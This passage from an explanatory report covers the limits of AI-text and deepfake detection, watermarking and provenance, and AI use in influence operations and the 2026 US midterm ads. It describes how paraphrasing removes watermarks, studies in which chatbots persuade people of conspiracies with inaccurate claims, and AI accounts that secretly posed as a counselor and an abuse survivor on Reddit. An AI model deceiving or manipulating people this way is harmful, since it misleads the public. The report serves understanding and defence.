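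Some academic tests are also less encouraging. *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (2026) found that detectors performed only moderately well on 32,000 texts. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) found that detectors did very well on the collection they were trained on and much worse on new subjects and generators. A good result for one detector is weak evidence of how well others work.

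Recognizing an author's style also has an offensive use, which is identifying people who write anonymously. In the same study by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews that had never been public. People who publish a lot under their own names can no longer count on anonymity elsewhere.

### A ceiling on detection

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) proved a limit on how well any detector of AI text can perform. The paper measures performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random machine text as more likely to be machine-written than a random human text. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

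The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between machine text and human text. TV is the largest difference, across all possible sets of texts, between the probability that a machine's text falls in the set and the probability that a person's text does. It is 0 if machines and people produce each text equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

The texts that a detector flags are one such set. The share of machine texts it catches can therefore exceed the share of human texts it wrongly flags by at most TV. If TV is 0.2, a detector that flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 21% of machine texts. Applying this rule at every possible threshold gives

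AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

which is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68 when TV is 0.2.

The proof doesn't show that machine text is becoming more like human text. Sadasivan and colleagues found a smaller total variation distance (TV) from human text for larger versions of GPT-2, but to measure it they had to sort the whole vocabulary into five groups. The newer tests suggest that ordinary AI text is still very distinctive, because a detector can catch 97% of AI texts while flagging 0.01% of human ones only if TV is at least about 0.97 for the texts in that test. The misses in Epoch AI's imitation test may mean that TV shrinks when somebody asks for a human style, or only that the detectors could be better.

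Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the limit but point out that it applies to a single text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a phrase appears in 60% of a machine's posts and 40% of a person's. The TV for a single post is 0.2, so one post is weak evidence. But if we call an account a machine whenever most of its posts contain the phrase, we will be right about 85% of the time with 25 posts and about 98% with 101. The number of posts needed grows roughly with 1/TV², so if the TV is halved, we need about four times as many.

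This helps a social network, which sees everything an account posts, more than it helps a teacher with one essay. The method assumes that the posts are independent and come from the same source, so mixing AI posts with one's own or dividing 100 posts among 100 accounts makes it less effective. Still, OpenAI's partners at the Middlebury Institute noted in 2019 that a detector that catches just 1% or 2% of a network's posts can raise reasonable suspicion about the network, provided it almost never flags human text.

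### Detectors that learned from old fakes

Detection results are much worse for images, audio and video. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes in 2024. They tested open-source detectors that had AUROC scores close to 1 on older academic datasets. The scores fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so a detector that falls from 0.96 to 0.48 does no better than guessing.

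Commercial detectors did better, but none reached 90% accuracy, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026). According to *VendorBench-100* (2026), these scores were well below the vendors' marketing claims. The trained analysts who labeled the collection agreed on 91% to 93% of a sample. They had an advantage because they could search for the original recording and check who had published it.

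The collection is harder to classify than typical social media content, because people often submitted items they couldn't judge themselves. But the analysts consulted commercial audio detectors when labeling some of the recordings, which probably inflates those detectors' measured accuracy. Open-source detectors improved when Chandra and colleagues retrained them on part of the collection, so some of their failure came from training on outdated fakes.

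Video generators have improved a great deal since 2024. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) tested seven established detectors on AI videos of crises from nine generators. With each detector set to flag 5% of the real videos, the detectors caught on average between 2.8% and 7.5% of the fakes, depending on the generator. Flagging videos at random would have caught 5%. A meta-analysis of 56 studies, cited in *DF26* (2026), found that people without special training also perform near chance on AI-generated videos.

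The best text results come from commercial detectors and the newest general models, while the seven video detectors are older tools tested on generators they were not trained on. The results therefore do not show that video is inherently harder to detect than text. A company that retrains its detector on each new generator may do much better, but it needs samples before it can start, while attackers can use the generator from the day it comes out.

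### Marks that generators add

A watermark avoids this delay, because the generator marks its output from the first day. Sadasivan and colleagues describe a popular method for text:

1. Before the model picks its next word, a secret key and the previous word determine a split of the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list.
2. The model raises the probability of the green words, then picks one word as usual.
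3. It does this for every word, with a new split each time.
4. Anyone with the key can later reconstruct the lists and count the green words.

Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each step. A person who doesn't know the lists will use about 100 green words in a 200-word text, give or take 7. A watermarked text might contain 140, a count that would occur by chance in fewer than one in ten million human texts. The watermark also avoids the theoretical ceiling on detection, because it makes machine text different from human text by design.

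Rewriting weakens a watermark. If only a quarter of the word pairs in a 200-word text survive, about 35 of those 50 words are still green, and about half of the other 150 are green by chance. That makes 110 green words, and about one human text in 11 scores that high. In experiments by Sadasivan and colleagues, repeated rewriting by another AI model cut the detection rate from 99.3% to 9.7%, with the detector set to flag 1% of human text. Raters judged that 77% of the rewritten passages preserved the content well. The researchers also worked out a watermark's hidden pattern by querying the model many times. Someone who knew the pattern could write an offensive text by hand and make it look as if a company's AI had produced it.

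Image watermarks work similarly, but they slightly change many pixels instead of word choices. Because the pattern covers the whole picture, it can survive some cropping and compression, though heavier editing can destroy it.

A signed provenance record is a statement attached to a file about where the file came from. C2PA, an industry standard, works roughly like this:

1. A camera or an AI system creates a picture, along with a record of the date and the device or system.
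2. It computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the picture and adds it to the record.
3. It signs the record with a secret key that belongs to the manufacturer or developer.
4. A viewer's software checks the signature, computes the fingerprint again and compares the two.

If somebody changes a single pixel, the fingerprints no longer match. An editing program that supports the standard can add a signed entry about what it changed. But a screenshot is a new file with no record, and a website can discard the record when it compresses an upload. A watermark is more likely to survive because it is part of the picture. A valid signature doesn't prove that a scene is genuine, since someone can point a signing camera at a screen showing a fake.

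Both methods work only if the people who make generators cooperate. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that every major text generator would have to use a watermark, or attackers would choose one that doesn't. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also leave the watermark out. Suppose that 20 of 100 pictures online are AI-made, that 16 of the 20 were marked when new, and that half of the marks survive. Eight pictures then have a readable mark, and 12 of the other 92 are AI-made. A missing mark therefore lowers the probability that a picture is AI-made only from 20% to 13%, and it is even weaker evidence when the picture comes from someone who intends to deceive.

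### The EU's marking duties

After withdrawing its text detector in 2023, OpenAI committed to helping users recognize AI-made audio and images. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act now requires companies that provide text, image, audio or video generators to mark the output in a machine-readable form. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), this duty applied from August 2, 2026 to systems that came onto the market on or after that day, and to older systems from December 2.

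The extra four months for older systems come from an amending regulation that took effect on July 27. Another law firm, Cobalt, says the European Commission has published guidelines and companies can follow a voluntary code of practice on marking. The other transparency duties in Article 50, such as telling people that a picture or video is a deepfake, kept their original dates, and companies don't have to label what their systems generated before August 2, according to Ropes & Gray.

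The duty has applied to older systems for only three days, so it is too early to judge compliance. Even if the large companies comply fully, people can still remove the marks or run a modified open-weight model. The main benefit will probably be letting software label ordinary AI content, most of which nobody is trying to hide.

### Made by AI, or made to deceive?

Even a perfect detector would show only whether AI made something, not whether it is true. According to a 2025 paper, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, but an article that AI helped to write can be entirely accurate. Zellers and colleagues noted in 2019 that software was already producing truthful news from templates. A platform that removed all AI text would lose such articles without removing any lies written by people.

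The labels in Deepfake-Eval-2024 show that whether AI made something and whether it misleads people can be very different questions. A recording by a skilled human impersonator counts as real because no AI made the voice, even if it fools everyone who hears it. A video dubbed into another language also counts as real, unless AI has adjusted the speaker's lips to match the new words. In that case it counts as fake, even if the translation is accurate.

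Whether a text counts as AI-written can depend on the definition. Desai and colleagues counted a person's text as AI prose if a model had edited it at all, and in the lightest case the model had changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram uses a higher threshold, so the two can classify the same text differently without either being wrong.

Finding deception takes other evidence. Zellers and colleagues acknowledged that their detectors relied mainly on patterns in the wording, whereas a reader can check an article's claims against known facts. An analyst can look for the original of a suspicious video. Platforms can use metadata, as OpenAI recommended in 2019, because accounts in an organized campaign may share an internet address or post at the same time, whether a person or a machine wrote the posts.

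## Influence operations and the 2026 US midterm elections

An influence operation is an organized and usually disguised effort to change what a public believes or does. Often it disguises only who is speaking, so every statement in it can be true and written by people rather than AI. AI has made parts of this work much cheaper, but has also given new tools to the people who expose such operations or answer their claims.

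### Cheap words, scarce readers

In August 2026 OpenAI exposed the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel that accounts in Russia were promoting. An article on its website called a German government "the Svetofor coalition". Germans call it the traffic light coalition, and *svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and some other Slavic languages. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the article was probably machine-translated from a Slavic language. ChatGPT didn't produce the article, but the operators used it for their social media posts and told it to remove any sign that the writer was Russian. A good language model therefore removes a clue that investigators used to rely on.

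Influence operators also use AI for clerical work. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes China-linked accounts whose users invented American and Chinese immigrant personas. These users asked ChatGPT for code to log in automatically and manage conversations on several social networks. An operator can also have a model write fifty versions of a message and keep the one that gets the most clicks, as advertisers do.

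AI-written propaganda can be persuasive. In *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) tested it on more than 8,000 Americans. Without reading an article, 24% agreed with the propaganda's main claims. That rose to 47% after reading real propaganda from covert foreign campaigns and about 44% after reading versions by GPT-3, a model from 2020.

But the researchers supplied the readers, and an operation has to find its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hired writer produces 20 comments an hour and each gets five views, while a model produces 2,000. If the platform removes 90% of the model's comments as spam and the rest still get five views each, hourly views rise only from 100 to 1,000, and those come from people scrolling past accounts they have never heard of. When OpenAI published its first report on such operations, in May 2024, its investigator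 Ben Nimmo said they still had "the old problem of how to get people to fall for it", as Michigan Public (2024) reported.

### How far the operations of 2026 spread

OpenAI rates each operation on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised before joining the company. Level 1 means the material stayed in one community on one platform. At level 4 it has reached the news media, at level 5 prominent people have amplified it, and at level 6 it has led to a policy change or a call for violence. The scale measures how far material spread, and a high rating doesn't mean anyone changed their mind.

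| Reported in 2026 | Origin | Activity | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | China | Posts about US technology policy, in two campaigns | 1 and 2 |
| August | Russia | The Burke Institute | Low 3 |
| October | Iran | Social media comments | 2 |
| October | Iran | Articles by invented journalists | 4 |
| October | Russia | A front research center in Latin America | 5 |

The October ratings were the first that OpenAI considered high-impact, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*.

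The Iranian case is the most informative because the same operators tried two methods. They generated batches of comments, which are the easiest thing to mass-produce with AI, but these got few likes, views or replies. They also used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and pitched them to editors under seven false names. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles over some 15 months. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers. Both methods used AI, so the difference in reach probably came from the editors, who gave the articles an audience and some credibility.

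The Russian operation relied even less on AI writing. Its Social Research Center hired people in Latin America who apparently didn't know who they were working for, and much of what it published was their own research. The operators also made fake documents. They claimed to have sent schools a false email in the name of Lima's education authority, telling them to hold events that mentioned a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that stories about the email appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. OpenAI concluded that both October operations closely resembled operations from before AI, though AI made some of the work easier.

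Using ChatGPT also made these operators easier to investigate. The Russians used it mainly to write internal reports for a superior, so OpenAI could read what they were trying to do and what they claimed to have achieved. Those claims are unreliable, since the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Investigators who see only the published material normally need a leak to get such reports. Operators who run an open-weight model don't expose their reports in this way.

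### Which operations get into the reports

OpenAI can describe only the operations it catches, and careless ones are easier to catch. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90 operations post bulk comments and ten plant stories in the press. If a company catches half of the first group but only a fifth of the second, its reports will cover 45 comment operations and two that plant stories. Planted stories will appear to make up 4% of operations instead of 10%, and the average operation will look less successful than it is. A company also chooses which cases to publish, and a dramatic case makes a better report, which biases the reports in the other direction.

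An AI company may also see only part of an influence operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators combine AI with ordinary websites and accounts, and sometimes use several companies' models. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help a person linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. Such a refusal protects the target only if the person can't get the same help from another model.

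The companies also have their own interests. One of the two Chinese campaigns in June claimed that AI data centers were raising families' electricity bills. CyberScoop pointed out that OpenAI, which wants to build data centers, is not neutral on this issue. OpenAI did not claim that foreign propaganda was behind Americans' opposition to data centers, and there was little sign that the campaign had reached anyone outside its own network.

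### $187 million of AI ads

Most of the political AI content that Americans saw before the midterms was probably overt. Campaigns and political groups paid to show it, usually under their own names. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports a total from the journalism site Poynter that is more than 3,000 times the figure for 2024.

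Most of the $187 million is the cost of airtime and online placement. AI has reduced the cost of producing ads, which was already the smaller expense. Generating a video may cost very little, but showing it to voters costs as much as showing any other ad.

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, followed the growth during the year:

| Counted by | AI ads found | Spending | Ads that didn't disclose AI |
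|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | 33 | $19.7 million | Not given |
| September 4 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 69% |
| October 11 | 220 | $137 million | Over 70% |

By May, spending on ads for Congress and governorships had reached almost $2 billion, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), so the AI ads made up about 1% of the total.

The Wesleyan Media Project found the ads in *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) by searching for AI disclaimers, following news reports and having its staff look for AI visuals. It calls its totals an undercount, because well-made AI footage can pass unnoticed. The disclosure figures are probably too favorable for the same reason, since labeled ads are easier to find than convincing unlabeled ones. The jump since 2024 may be partly due to closer tracking, since in May 2026 the group described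 its tracking of AI ads as new.

In September, unlabeled ads made up 69% of the ads but received 78% of the spending, an average of about $550,000 each, compared with $350,000 for labeled ads.

Some campaigns used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake. At the other extreme, an ad for Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, showed the Democrat James Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving a speech about God and gender that he never gave. Talarico called it lying (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). It is unclear how many viewers believed the speech was real, and the crayon was a fairly strong sign that it was not.

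No federal law covers political ads made with AI, though more than 30 states had passed some rule by June, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*. The state rules haven't always worked. New York requires disclosure, but an ad for Bruce Blakeman, a candidate for governor, showed an AI-made Governor Kathy Hochul walking in a park with New York City's mayor. The ad said in small print that Blakeman's campaign had paid for it, but it never mentioned AI. The state's Democrats filed a complaint in August, Goldin (2026) reports in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*. Texas bans political deepfakes only in the last 30 days before an election. By June 22, months before that period, one group's AI ads about Talarico had been shown on Facebook about 1.4 million times, according to PolitiFact.

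Republican campaigns and groups accounted for 81% of the ads in the October count and 88% of the spending. Both parties could buy the same video generators, so neither had earlier access. Travis Ridout, who helps direct the Wesleyan project, thinks Republicans used AI more because their voters were more comfortable with it.

In September it was still unclear whether AI-generated ads would bring voters to the polls (Brumfiel, 2026, *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere*), and spending figures can't show whether the ads changed any votes. Ridout worries about two effects that a count of deceived viewers would miss: some people may be swayed by an ad they know is artificial, and others may stop believing anything.

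### Conversations that change minds

Posts and ads are one-way. A chatbot can respond to what a particular person believes, and here the evidence of persuasion is much stronger.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI*, recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each described the theory and the evidence for it, then rated their belief from 0 to 100. They then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against the theory and the participant's evidence in one group and discussed an unrelated topic in the other. The arguments lowered belief by about 20% on average, which would take someone from 80 to 64, and the effect was as large two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found one misleading and none false.

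This method can be used to promote false beliefs as well as correct them. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), some of the same researchers had GPT-4o argue either for or against conspiracy theories that 2,724 people were unsure about. A version without safeguards raised belief when arguing for a theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against one, and the ordinary version did nearly the same. A further, corrective conversation reversed the new beliefs. The model also became much worse at promoting conspiracies when instructed to use only accurate information, but an attacker would leave that instruction out.

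*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) studied what makes a chatbot persuasive on ordinary political questions. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked with 19 models about 707 issues. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added little. The most persuasive approach was to fill the conversation with factual claims.

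The researchers checked over 466,000 of those claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Instructing GPT-4o to rely on information lowered the accurate share of its claims from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive setup moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, but roughly 30% of its claims were inaccurate. That is a serious drawback for an honest campaigner, but a dishonest one may not care. Persuasion training also brought a small open-weight model up to about the level of GPT-4o, so attackers can get this ability even if a company's models refuse to help them.

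The participants in all these experiments had agreed to talk, usually for payment. If an operation contacts a million voters, 1% of them hold a full conversation and each of those moves by ten points, the average shift across the million is a tenth of a point. Reaching people is still the obstacle for attackers, and equally for defenders, since people who are sure of a conspiracy theory rarely ask a chatbot to refute it.

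### Personas that work together

Influence operations can get past that obstacle by joining communities where people already talk. In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) warn about groups of AI personas that remember earlier conversations, coordinate with one another and learn which messages work. Operators would use them to make an opinion look common, since people take cues from what others around them seem to think.

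People are poor at spotting such personas one at a time. In *LLMs Among Us* (2024), Radivojevic and colleagues at Notre Dame mixed people and AI accounts in political discussions on a small social network. Participants told them apart correctly only 42% of the time. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran a less ethical test on a Reddit forum where people invite others to try to change their minds. Over several months, their AI accounts posted more than 1,000 comments, some while posing as a trauma counselor or a rape survivor. The moderators learned of the test only when the researchers told them in March 2025.

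Neither test provided the metadata that a platform can use to find coordinated accounts. But a swarm whose personas write differently and are active at different hours would leave fewer traces in that metadata, and OpenAI's cases from 2026 suggest that operators haven't needed to do this yet.

### Notes that AI writes

Community Notes is X's system for adding context to misleading posts. Volunteers write the notes and rate one another's, and X shows a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. The original version of the system fits each rating to

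μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

where μ is the average rating, iᵤ is how generous the rater is, and fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. What remains, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for people who like it because it suits their side. X showed notes that scored at least about 0.4.

Suppose μ is 0.4, raters on the two sides have fᵤ of 1 and −1, and all raters are equally generous. If 90% of one side and 10% of the other find a note helpful, the viewpoint term accounts for the difference (fₙ = 0.4) and iₙ is only 0.1, so the note stays hidden. If 85% of both sides find it helpful, iₙ is 0.45 and the note appears.

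Agreement on a note takes time, so the note often appears after most people have seen the post. *Community Notes Reduce Engagement with and Diffusion of False Information Online* (Slaughter et al., 2025) found that notes reduced reposts by 46% after they were attached, but by only about 12% over a post's whole life.

In July 2025 X began letting developers connect AI models that write Community Notes. People still rate the notes. Suppose a volunteer takes eight hours to notice a post and write a note, rating takes another six hours, and half of the post's remaining views happen every three hours. The note then appears after 14 hours, when 96% of the views have already happened. If an AI model writes the note almost immediately, it appears after six hours, when 75% of the views have happened, so about six times as many views include the note.

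Raters seem to like AI-written notes, which matters because speed would be useless if people distrusted them. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports a three-month trial of an AI note writer on X, comparing its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people wrote about the same posts. Raters across the political spectrum rated the AI notes higher. The limit is now the raters' time, much as reviewers' time limits AI-written patches. If AI multiplies the notes by ten and the number of ratings stays the same, each note gets a tenth as many ratings on average, and good ones may never reach the threshold.

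Professional fact-checkers use AI mainly to find claims to check. Full Fact, a British charity, built software that transcribes broadcasts, picks out checkable claims and matches them to earlier fact-checks, so a politician's repeated falsehood doesn't require new research. Letting a model judge whether claims are true is riskier. DeVerna and colleagues (2024) found that an early version of ChatGPT identified 90% of false headlines, yet its verdicts did not make readers better at telling true headlines from false ones. The model was often unsure about true headlines, and when it wrongly called one false, readers believed that headline less. Newer models make fewer such mistakes.

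### Dismantling the defense

While these tools improved, much of the American system for countering influence operations closed. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop paying outside fact-checkers in the United States and adopt notes like X's. The government's cuts came at about the same time:

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | Congress lets the State Department's Global Engagement Center expire |
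| February 2025 | The Justice Department disbands the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force |
| April 2025 | The State Department closes the center's successor |
| April 2025 | The National Science Foundation cancels grants for research on misinformation |
| August 2025 | The director of national intelligence announces cuts to the Foreign Malign Influence Center |

The case for the cuts rests on free speech, and real examples support it. In October 2020, after the FBI had warned platforms to expect leaks of hacked material, Twitter blocked links to a *New York Post* story about Hunter Biden's laptop and Facebook limited the story's spread, though the laptop was real. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said that the Biden administration had pressed the company to remove posts about COVID-19, including humor, and that Meta's fact-checkers had been too politically biased. Conservatives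 also objected that the Global Engagement Center had funded a group whose ratings of American news sites could drive away advertisers. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a lawsuit over government pressure on platforms because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful.

OpenAI's data center case shows why the objection is hard to dismiss. Many Americans believe that data centers raise their bills, and the Chinese accounts repeated what they were already saying. An office that acted against the message would also suppress Americans' own opinions. It can avoid this by acting only against the deception, for instance by exposing accounts in China that pose as Americans. Supporters of the closed offices say that the offices mostly did this. Critics answer that an agency with the power to decide which opinions are foreign propaganda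 will be tempted to use that power at home.

Nobody has measured how the cuts affected the reach of foreign operations. Public reports are a poor measure because closing the offices that look for operations also reduces the number found. More of the work now falls to AI companies, which can ban an account but can't take down what it promoted. The Burke Institute's website was still online and publishing after OpenAI exposed it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*.
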